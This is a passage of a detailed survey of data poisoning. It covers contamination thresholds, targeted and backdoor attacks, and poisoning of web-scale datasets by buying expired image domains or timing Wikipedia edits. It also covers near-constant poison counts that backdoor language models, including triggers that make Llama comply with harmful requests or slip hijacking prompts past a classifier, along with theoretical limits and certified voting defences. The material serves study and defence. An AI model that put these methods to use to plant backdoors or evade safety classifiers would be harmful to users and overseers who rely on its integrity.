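| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 22.8 |

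At the predicted budget, the attack achieved between 92% and 98% of the target's loss of accuracy. This good match depends partly on a convenient choice of constant. Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant, 0.278, for problems with ten or 200 classes because they considered it more indicative. The bound they prove for those problems is about four times lower with ten classes and eleven times lower with 200.

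The threshold is also a poor guide to how much accuracy an attacker can take away. With too few bad examples, training doesn't reach the target, but the model can still lose much of its accuracy. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points at a budget of 3%, well over half of the target's accuracy loss, although the predicted budget for reaching the target was 129%.

The bad images in these tests could have pixel values outside the range of real pictures. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy with 3% bad data shrank from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports a much stronger attack under this restriction. Corrupting 2.5% of CIFAR-10's training images lowered accuracy by 14 points, to 78%, while Gradient Canceling lowered it by less than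 one point when it had to produce valid images. The newer attack calculates how changes to the training images affect the final loss through all of training, much as MAGIC did for the weights of examples.

By comparison, ResNet-34 lost about five points on the same data when 9% of the labels had human errors. However, the attacker in the 2025 experiment knew the victim's entire training procedure, and the experimenters had adapted that procedure to respond smoothly to changes in the data. A real attacker would rarely have either advantage.

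Simple label flips can have no measurable effect at low rates and a large effect at slightly higher ones. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) flipped labels in the training data of a small quantum classifier that detects network attacks. With 5% or 10% of the attack labels flipped, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. Somewhere between 10% and 15%, accuracy collapsed to nearly the same low level in all five training runs. Clean accuracy varied by about eight points from run to run, so a modest loss at the lower rates would have gone unnoticed.

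### Changing the answer for one input

Xu and colleagues ran their attack on 100 test pictures of planes. For each picture, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes, retraining it eight times per attempt. The altered training images kept their correct labels, and the changes were too small for a person to notice.

The attack's success rate averaged 79% but varied widely. The attack worked every time in 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong class, and less than 40% of the time in 17% of them. Pictures that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. Among planes, the success rate was 47% for the 50 most consistently classified pictures and 94% for the 50 least consistently classified.

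Smaller budgets widen the gap. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs, which are easy to attack at 1%.

| Altered share of training images | Consistently classified dogs | Inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

At 0.1%, the attacker alters only 50 of the 50,000 training images. Controlling a larger share sometimes helps a hard attack only a little. On another group of consistently classified pictures, raising the share from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%.

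Some of the easy successes may not be due to the attack, because across all ten classes the clean network already gave the attacker's intended answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong class. Xu and colleagues left these out when they tested their predictions of difficulty, but the averages for inconsistently classified pictures may include them. The attacker also knows the clean training data, network design, training method and test picture, and Xu and colleagues note that success drops severely when an attacker has to work with a substitute model.

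They also applied Lu's threshold to single pictures, with a target network changed just enough to get one picture wrong. The average thresholds ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, depending on the classes. These figures use the ten-class constant. The two-class constant from the table above would make them about four times higher, roughly 0.2% to 1.3%, which is still about a hundredth or less of the 129% for the ResNet-18 target that lost 21.7 points. For neural networks the threshold is only a necessary condition, and it varied a lot between pictures, but a gap that large supports the view that a single error requires far less cancelling.

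Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that finding the exact minimum number of training labels an attacker must change to flip one test prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known method is fast on every large problem of this kind, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

An attacker can also target a whole class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of recognising vehicles by sound, relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, or 0.5% of the training set. The resulting classifier identified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the 48 were roughly one truck in six. According to the paper, ruining a class can't lower overall accuracy by more than the class's share of the data, which makes rare classes attractive targets.

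Its figures are a little odd, however. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, yet accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Either the clean classifier already misclassified most trucks in some other way, or gains on other vehicles made up the difference.

### Why a stronger trigger can make a weaker backdoor

A backdoor can need very little poisoned data because the trigger may lie in a direction in which the clean data barely vary. If the clean inputs don't vary in that direction at all, a weight on the trigger changes no clean prediction, so the clean examples produce no gradient to oppose it.

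Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single bad example can plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common kind of neural network, with little effect on clean accuracy. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual training examples, only general facts such as the size of the training set and how large its inputs can be.

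The theorem requires the bad example to be very large. For one form of linear classification, its length must exceed ncR, where n is the number of training examples, R is the greatest length of a clean input, and c is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the bad example and any clean input, which measures how closely they line up. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, the bad example must be more than 1,000 times as long as any clean input. Much smaller bad examples worked in experiments on real data. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch these examples, but a simple check on input size would stop the extreme cases. Experiments with language models have likewise found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough.

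Most backdoor attacks use more examples and subtler triggers, so the attacker must choose how strong to make the trigger in the training data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of this choice for linear classifiers with about as many features as training examples. In the paper's model, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. The attacker takes some negative examples, adds a trigger of strength α and relabels them positive. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed because, for example, a sticker on a road sign can only be so big.

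For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the trained classifier's weight on the trigger is approximately

εq(1 + 2(1 − ε)M)α / (1 + M + εq(1 + (1 − ε)M)α²)

where ε is the contamination rate. M is larger when the true classes are easier to separate, and q is larger when the clean data vary less in the trigger's direction. Because α appears once above the line and squared below it, the weight rises with the trigger's strength at first and then falls. A very strong trigger needs only a small weight for the classifier to fit the bad examples, and that small weight does little for the weaker trigger at test time. With M = q = 1 the formula gives these weights:

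| Trigger strength in training | ε = 5% | ε = 20% | ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.220 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.236 | 0.244 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

Adding bad examples greatly increases the weight on a weak trigger but slightly reduces it on a very strong one. At 5% contamination, making the trigger five times stronger more than doubles the weight with no extra bad examples, so the contamination rate alone is a poor predictor of how well a backdoor will work. The formula also implies that triggers work best in the directions where clean data vary least, because q is largest there.

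Clean accuracy rises with the trigger's strength. At zero strength, the bad examples are mislabelled negatives that make the real classes harder to learn. A strong trigger lets the classifier fit them separately. At every strength, adding more bad examples weakens what the classifier learns about the real classes. This alone makes triggered inputs easier to flip, so the attack's success rate may not fall even when the classifier puts less weight on the trigger.

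Logistic regression on CIFAR-10's planes and cars closely followed the theory's predictions. ResNet-18 showed the same rise and fall in attack success at 5% contamination, averaged over 25 runs, although the theory doesn't cover deep networks.

### Can outsiders alter real training data?

All these budgets assume that the attacker can get bad examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to do this.

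The first exploits collections such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images but doesn't include the images, so each user has to download them. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys them controls what users download from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains from this and other collections and served only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

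Researchers simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M to test whether changing a tiny share of the data would matter. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model to match images with captions. The model then gave a chosen image the wrong class in 60% of cases. Attacks intended to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

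The second method targets Wikipedia. Many text collections copy its articles from snapshots taken twice a month. The snapshot software reads the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, based on past edits and how long editors took to undo them. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

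The researchers searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had already used the first method, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six collections published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Checking hashes can also exclude usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older collection, only 1.1 million matched their originals. Three large collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, did not include hashes.

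Attackers may not need to alter a dataset directly if they can influence how it is labeled. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus programs. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) shows that an outsider can submit files that antivirus programs label wrongly, and that detectors trained on those labels then misjudge chosen files. The tests covered 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets, with labels from Microsoft Defender or from a group of 13 antivirus programs. The attack was effective when the labels came from a single program.

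## Is it the fraction or the number of bad examples that matters?

Replacing 0.00025% of the images in LAION-400M changed a model's answer for a chosen image in most attempts. Such a small share should have had almost no effect if harm depended only on the contamination rate. So for some attacks, the number of bad examples appears to matter more than their share, and adding clean data can even help the attacker.

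The argument for the fraction is that training minimizes a loss averaged over all examples, so each bad example counts for less as the dataset grows. If an attacker adds 100 bad examples to 10,000 clean ones and the clean set then grows to a million, each bad example's weight in the average falls to about a hundredth of what it was. Under the quadratic law for average damage, the harm falls to about a ten-thousandth.

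Clean examples don't counteract a trigger that none of them contains. An example is an invented word that appears only in 100 spam emails labeled "legitimate" in a filter's training set.

The training procedure then determines how far the word's weight moves. Networks usually learn from small random batches, and each step follows the average gradient of one batch. With batches of 64, a bad email contributes 1/64 of its own gradient to one step in each pass through the data. Adding clean emails makes each pass longer but leaves the total contribution of the 100 bad ones about the same. If the engineer fixes the number of steps instead of the number of passes, the network sees each bad email less often as the clean set grows, so the fraction matters again. A penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step also restores some of the diluting effect of clean emails.

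The backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues is the limiting case, since it uses a single bad example. That example has to be longer for a larger training set only because clean examples overlap with its direction. Without any overlap, the length that guarantees success depends only on how heavily training penalises large weights relative to the loss on each example, not on the number of clean examples.

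### The same 250 documents at every size

The strongest evidence that the number matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, and the largest here trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learnt the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger.

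An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 100 documents that failed in the smallest model made up about 0.0014% of its tokens, almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest.

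Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset some of the dilution in this comparison. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. At each size, the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect across that fourfold range of text.

They found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many bad examples the attack needed. In another, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 bad examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples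 are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

For the German backdoor, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the size of the training set and m the number of bad examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more bad ones to keep the same success rate. The formula describes the growth better than the level, because it puts 80% success at 32 to 37 bad examples, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

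### A near-constant number is not a universal one

The number of bad examples needed can change several-fold with training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 bad ones to pass 80% success with GPT-3.5-turbo at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at one sixteenth of that rate. In a test on another model, bad examples were also less effective when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates involving bad data also matters.

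The aim of the attack matters too. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs, varying the numbers of good and bad examples separately. No model learnt the behaviour reliably from fewer than 750 bad examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models and aims. A backdoor that caused misclassification succeeded almost every time in some models but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

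Clean data can also weaken a backdoor if it comes after the bad examples instead of being mixed in with them. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100,000 further clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate in the fine-tuned Llama model close to zero. Backdoors planted during pretraining, the initial training on general text, faded more slowly. Examples that directly contradicted the learned behaviour worked faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

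Souly and colleagues' results all concern generated text, so they do not establish a near-constant number for classifiers. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 546 clean examples to distinguish benign prompts from attempts to hijack an AI system. With ten poisoned examples added, the trigger got 1.7% of the hijacking attempts past the classifier. With 25, it got all of them past, and accuracy on clean prompts was still about 96%. A larger model needed only about 15. But Lelle didn't vary the number of clean examples, so his experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, which was 4.4% with 25 examples.

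*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theory that does apply to classifiers. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and α the strength of the trigger, which is the same in training and at test time. When π is small, the backdoor's success depends on πα² in a linear classifier and on πα⁴ in a model that can also learn a new feature for detecting the trigger. If π falls to a hundredth of its value, the trigger must be ten times as strong to succeed equally well in the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the other model. In the paper's image experiments, neural networks likewise needed weaker triggers when their internal features could change during training.

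Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the language-model results, but it explains them only partly. Their theory assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't include the number of bad examples. In the theory, a smaller share still weakens the attack when the trigger strength is fixed, and Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger while the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

### Clean digits that strengthened a backdoor

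Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data made a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on correctly labelled MNIST images until it reached about 97% accuracy, then trained it further on contaminated data.

The bad examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each labelled "7" and marked with a trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner. The training set also had 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the trigger. Half of the images without the trigger had a similar square in the bottom left corner, so the network couldn't just learn that any white square means 7.

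The researchers then put the trigger on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training. The network classified only 9.8% of them as a 7. When the researchers trained a second network with 9,000 additional correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger, it classified 60.5% of them as a 7. Both percentages are averages over 20 runs. When test images lacked the trigger, the second network classified at most 0.3% of them as a 7.

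Adding the clean images lowered the contamination rate from 20% to 4.3%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the network also saw each bad image about eight times instead of 38. Both changes should have weakened the backdoor.

A larger training set doesn't by itself explain the rise. When Clarke and colleagues instead added the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%.

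The results for the digits 0 to 4 help explain what happened. With or without the extra clean images in training, the network called almost all of these digits a 7 when they carried the white-square trigger. The network trained without the clean images also called 83.5% of them a 7 when the trigger was absent. It had learnt to label the digits 0 to 4 as sevens and had largely ignored the trigger. About half of all MNIST test images show these digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem. Adding the clean images removed this error and left the trigger as the only explanation for the wrong labels. The network then called other digits a 7 too when they carried the trigger.

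So the clean data increased only some kinds of triggered error. It hid a failure that had been obvious on one group of digits and spread it to digits the attacker had never altered.

### Two features that always occur together

A model with two features reproduces this effect. The task feature represents what the bad examples share with similar clean ones, which here is looking like a digit from 0 to 4. The other feature represents the trigger. The task feature has the value 3 when present and the trigger feature has the value 1, because a whole digit is more prominent than a small square. The model outputs a weighted sum of the two features, which should be 1 for "call this a 7" and 0 otherwise.

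Every bad example has both features, so fitting them requires only

3w_task + w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The model could use only the trigger, with w_task = 0 and w_trigger = 1, or only the task, with w_task = 1/3 and w_trigger = 0. Training with a slight penalty on squared weights gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, w_task = 0.3 and w_trigger = 0.1. The task then contributes 0.9 of the output and the trigger 0.1, so an input with the trigger alone, like a 5 with the white square, scores only 0.1.

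A clean example of the same task has the first feature but not the second, and should score 0:

3w_task = 0

Both equations hold only if w_task = 0 and w_trigger = 1. The trigger now produces the whole effect, ten times as much as before, although the bad examples are unchanged. Clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 have neither feature, so they don't help determine which one is responsible. This agrees with the experiment, where adding them didn't strengthen the backdoor.

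Clarke and colleagues derive a general formula for this model when the penalty isn't negligible. With m bad and n clean examples, the trigger's share of the full effect is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones in the task feature, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. The constant a is the penalty divided by the square of the task value, and c is the penalty divided by the square of the trigger value, so c is nine times a in the example above. The table uses q = 1 and the constants from the paper's illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

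| Bad examples | No clean examples | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Neither the number of bad examples nor their fraction alone determines the result. In the first column, where there are no clean examples to compare them with, having a hundred times more bad examples makes almost no difference. The contamination rate is 4.8% both for 500 bad examples among 10,000 clean ones and for 5,000 among 100,000, but the effect is about three times as large in the second case. In the top row, there are too few bad examples for any amount of clean data to help.

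The formula applies when the penalty is fixed and the losses of all the examples are summed. If the engineer averages the losses instead and keeps the same penalty, a and c grow in proportion to the training set. Then c/m is proportional to 1/ε, and diluting the bad examples with enough clean data will eventually weaken the backdoor.

### The minimum in language models

Clarke and colleagues developed the explanation mainly for language models. They instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can learn another model's behavior from such data if both started from the same parameters. After training on 5,000 of these lists, the original Qwen3-8B never answered Michael in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without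 the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered the other users in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

Measurements inside two trained models fit the two-feature account. In a model trained only on lists from the German-instructed copy, the internal state shifted slightly towards German for every user. In a model trained on the mixture, the state shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other users.

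The effect still required a minimum number of bad examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 bad ones had no effect. With 500, the model answered 18% of Michael's prompts in German, and with 1,500 it did so for 70%. For another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the minimum was a few thousand.

The minimum of about 500 applies to batches of 128 examples. In batches of 64 or fewer, 500 bad lists had no effect in any run. The backdoor began to appear when batches were large enough to contain about one bad list on average. Adding clean data beyond that point could weaken it again. The digit classifier behaved similarly. With only 50 bad images, its triggered error fell from 13.0% to 9.3% when the number of clean images rose from 5,000 to 9,000.

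The two-feature model has no batches, so it can't explain this dependence. It also can't explain why Gemma learnt the German backdoor from 50,000 or more bad lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues treat the model as a simplified hypothesis.

### Choosing between fraction, count and contrast

The fraction is the useful measure when clean examples contradict the bad ones on the same kinds of input, as they usually do with accidental label errors and attacks on overall accuracy. This can also apply to language models. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model passed a hidden preference to another through its training data. When a quarter of the data came instead from a model without the preference, the transfer almost stopped. No trigger distinguished the two sources, so the clean examples directly opposed the preference.

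The number of bad examples is more useful than the fraction for a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the fraction of poisoned text that was enough to backdoor the largest model would be only about a dozen documents for the smallest, and 100 documents failed to backdoor that model. But the number should be reported with the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The number needed also varies with what the model has to learn, and one conjecture is that fewer bad examples are enough to do damage when the task needs more clean data.

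When the bad examples share a feature besides the trigger, contrast matters, and the relevant count is the number of clean examples that have that feature but lack the trigger. Unrelated clean data may add nothing. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared.

This also suggests why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from adding clean data. Their Llama training sets paired every bad example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused. The model always had the contrast it needed, so the remaining clean data added little.

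An engineer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is mixed with other data. In the digit experiment, such a test would have revealed the wrong labels on 0 to 4 but greatly understated the trigger's effect on the other digits.

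## What can be guaranteed against the worst possible contamination?

An experiment measures the harm done by one attack, but a cleverer attack might do more. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every possible set of bad examples up to a given size.

### The breakdown point

For simple estimates such as averages, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to a mean, whereas the median has a breakdown point of one half. With 499 bad values out of 1,000, the median still lies within the range of the clean ones. No reasonable estimate has a higher breakdown point, because if half the data were bad, the bad values could look just like a clean sample centred somewhere else, and nothing in the data would show which group was genuine.

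Breakdown points don't carry over directly to classifiers, because an error rate can't grow without limit and the size of a parameter is a poor measure of the damage. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier changes none of its decisions, but a small shift in its boundary can change many.

A classifier can also fail before the estimates inside it break down. This happens with the two bell curves when the classifier compares medians instead of means and the positive class contains stray points at −10. When the stray points reach 48.8% of that class, its median has fallen to −1, the same as the negative median. Just above that share, the classifier swaps its labels, although the positive median has moved by only two units. The classifier based on means swapped its labels at 18.2%. Positives are half of the training set here, so the contamination rate is about 24%. If they were 1% of the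 training set, a rate of about 0.5% would cause the same swap.

### Two truths that look alike

A limit for classifiers comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each training example in their model is clean with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise an adversary supplies it, knowing the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's current state. The learner must, with high probability, bring both the false-positive and the false-negative rate below a target e, whatever the correct rule and the distribution. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can do this unless

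ε < e / (1 + e)

An error of at most 5% can be guaranteed only if the contamination rate is below 4.76%. Equivalently, the injection budget p must be smaller than the guaranteed error e. This limit applies to every learning algorithm and any amount of data, unlike the threshold of Lu and colleagues, which concerned one target model.

The proof constructs two possible truths that produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter receives these 2,100 emails:

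| Kind of email | Labelled "spam" | Labelled "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Pill adverts | 950 | 0 |
| Prize notices | 50 | 50 |
| Invoices | 50 | 50 |
| Personal letters | 0 | 950 |

Prize notices may be spam and invoices legitimate, in which case an adversary planted the 100 emails with the opposite labels. Or invoices may be spam and prize notices legitimate, in which case the adversary planted the other 100. Either way, the contamination rate is 100/2,100, or 4.76%. However the filter classifies the two disputed kinds, it gets at least one of them wrong in at least one of these cases, and so misjudges 5% of the spam or 5% of the legitimate email. More data would not help, because all the numbers in the table would grow in proportion.

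The argument requires a set of candidate rules that includes two like these. The two rules must agree on some positives and some negatives, and each must label as positive some examples that the other labels negative. Most rule sets of practical interest meet this condition.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the limit as 2e/(1 + 2e), or 9.1% for a 5% error. The difference probably comes from allowing the classifier to guess at random. A filter that tossed a coin for each prize notice and invoice would get half of them wrong on average, so the adversary would need the disputed kinds of message to be twice as common to cause the same error.

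The limit applies to the least favourable distribution, and a particular data set may tolerate much more contamination. It also depends on what the adversary is allowed to do, since purely random label flips do not change the best decision as long as the flip rate is below one half.

A learner that sees only one class can tolerate much less contamination. Kearns and Li consider rules that accept an input as positive if it meets every condition on some list, with the conditions drawn from n yes-or-no features. To reach an error rate of e, a learner that sees only positive examples needs a contamination rate below e/(n − 1), which is 0.26% when e is 5% and n is 20. The adversary plants one kind of negative among the examples as often as each of several rare kinds of positive occurs, so the learner can't tell which of these kinds is negative. One-class detectors are in a similar position if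 "positive" means normal.

### What efficient algorithms achieve

Practical algorithms may tolerate much less contamination than the limit allows. Kearns and Li show that, with enough data, a learner can reach the target error e at any contamination rate below e/4, or 1.25% for a 5% error, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. But finding this rule can require an exhaustive search, which is infeasible for large sets of rules. The strategy also needs a lot of data as contamination approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the minimum number of examples grows with the inverse square of the remaining gap, so a gap one tenth the size takes about 100 times as many.

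Kearns and Li also give an efficient general method. It runs an ordinary learner on many separate samples, in the hope that at least one contains no bad examples, then uses fresh data to pick the best resulting classifier. If the learner needs s examples, the method tolerates a contamination rate of roughly log(s)/s. At that rate, about one in every s samples of that size contains no bad examples. For s = 10,000, the rate is about 0.09%, far below 4.76%.

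According to the survey, improving on this seems quite hard for algorithms that must work on any distribution, but assumptions about the data help a great deal. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) describes efficient algorithms that learn linear classifiers and tolerate a fixed contamination rate, no matter how small the target error is. They require a wide gap between the classes and data without heavy tails, which rules out the distributions that cause the limit.

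### The lethal dose conjecture

Even with a guarantee of 5% error, a targeted attacker can succeed if the one input they care about is among the 5%. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a separate limit for each input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can classify the input reliably. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

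If a picture takes 500 clean examples to classify reliably and the training set has 50,000, the tolerable number of bad examples is on the order of 100, or 0.2% of the set. If a harder picture takes 5,000 clean examples, the tolerable number is on the order of 10. These are only orders of magnitude because the conjecture doesn't specify a constant factor.

Intuitively, a random sample of n examples from the poisoned set would contain about one poisoned example, so a learner could no longer count on seeing enough clean data. The attacker in the conjecture knows the clean distribution and can add and remove examples. The conjecture also has to exclude learners that ignore their training data, such as a program that always answers "cat", because poisoning can't affect them.

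Wang and colleagues prove the rule for three idealised problems. In the easiest one to follow, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise their labels. With 1,000 equally common inputs and 50,000 examples, each input appears about 50 times. The learner must see an input at least once to learn its label, which takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. An attacker can make that label undecidable by relabelling half of the input's 50 copies. Each relabelling counts as one removal and one addition, so the attack takes about 50 changes, which equals N/n (50,000/1,000).

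In the second problem, the learner can already tell k groups apart and only needs to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker who controls about 1/k of the training data can prevent it. In the third problem, the classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, and the tolerable share of bad data also shrinks as the input gets closer to being equally far from two class centres.

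The argument about prize notices and invoices has a more general counterpart. Suppose an input has different correct labels under two hypotheses, and the distributions of training data under those hypotheses differ by a total variation distance δ, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the hypotheses apart. An attacker who changes an average of δN of the N training examples can make data from one hypothesis look exactly like data from the other. With δ = 1%, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 clean examples, and an attacker who changes an average of 1% of the training set can prevent any defence from telling which label is correct.

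Under the conjecture, the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows with the training set. Souly and colleagues, however, found that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they trained. Both can be true because the conjecture describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training may tolerate far fewer poisoned examples.

Apparently nobody has proved the conjecture in general or refuted it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the conjecture concerns targeted attacks, but that averaging the tolerable number of poisoned samples over test inputs would extend it to attacks on overall accuracy.

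### Voting among separately trained models

The conjecture suggests a defence in which the N training examples are divided into N/n parts, each just large enough to train a model that usually classifies the input correctly. The models then vote, and because there are N/n of them, the correct answer's lead is proportional to N/n.

Levine and Feizi (2020) had already built such a defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k parts based only on the example itself. A separate model is trained on each part, and the models vote on the predicted class. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

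Suppose 170 of 250 models vote "cat" and 80 vote "dog", a lead of 90. An added example can change at most one vote, and each switch from "cat" to "dog" cuts the lead by two. After 45 switches the classes are tied at 125, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay "cat" with up to 45 added examples, or 44 if the rule for ties favours "dog". An altered example can change two votes, because the old version disappears from one part of the training data and the new version may land in another, so the guarantee covers only 22 altered examples.

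An operator can calculate this certificate from a training set that is already poisoned. If the lead is 90 and the set contains no more than 44 planted examples, the models would have given the same answer without them. That answer could still be wrong, since the certificate doesn't guarantee that models trained on clean data are accurate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

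*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improved the certificates by adding a second round of voting. The first round selects the two leading classes, and every model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Models that voted for a third class in the first round now usually add to the winner's lead. The certificate also has to cover attacks on the first round, such as those that push the right class out of the top two.

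The table shows their results when 16 networks with different random seeds are trained on each part and their scores are averaged. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under any attack of the stated size. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Training set | Parts | Examples added or removed | Largest attack as a share of clean data | Certified accuracy |
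|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 100 / 300 / 500 | 0.83% | 92.7% / 81.8% / 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 0.04% | 61.9% / 52.7% / 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 10 / 20 / 60 | 0.12% | 46.9% / 39.5% / 15.0% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 0.05% | 83.7% / 77.8% / 58.0% |

Rezaei and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 47.6% against 20 changes to the CIFAR-10 training set, with the data split into 50 parts and 32 networks trained on each part instead of 16. That result looks odd because, in their other tests, doubling the number of networks changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

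### The cost in clean accuracy

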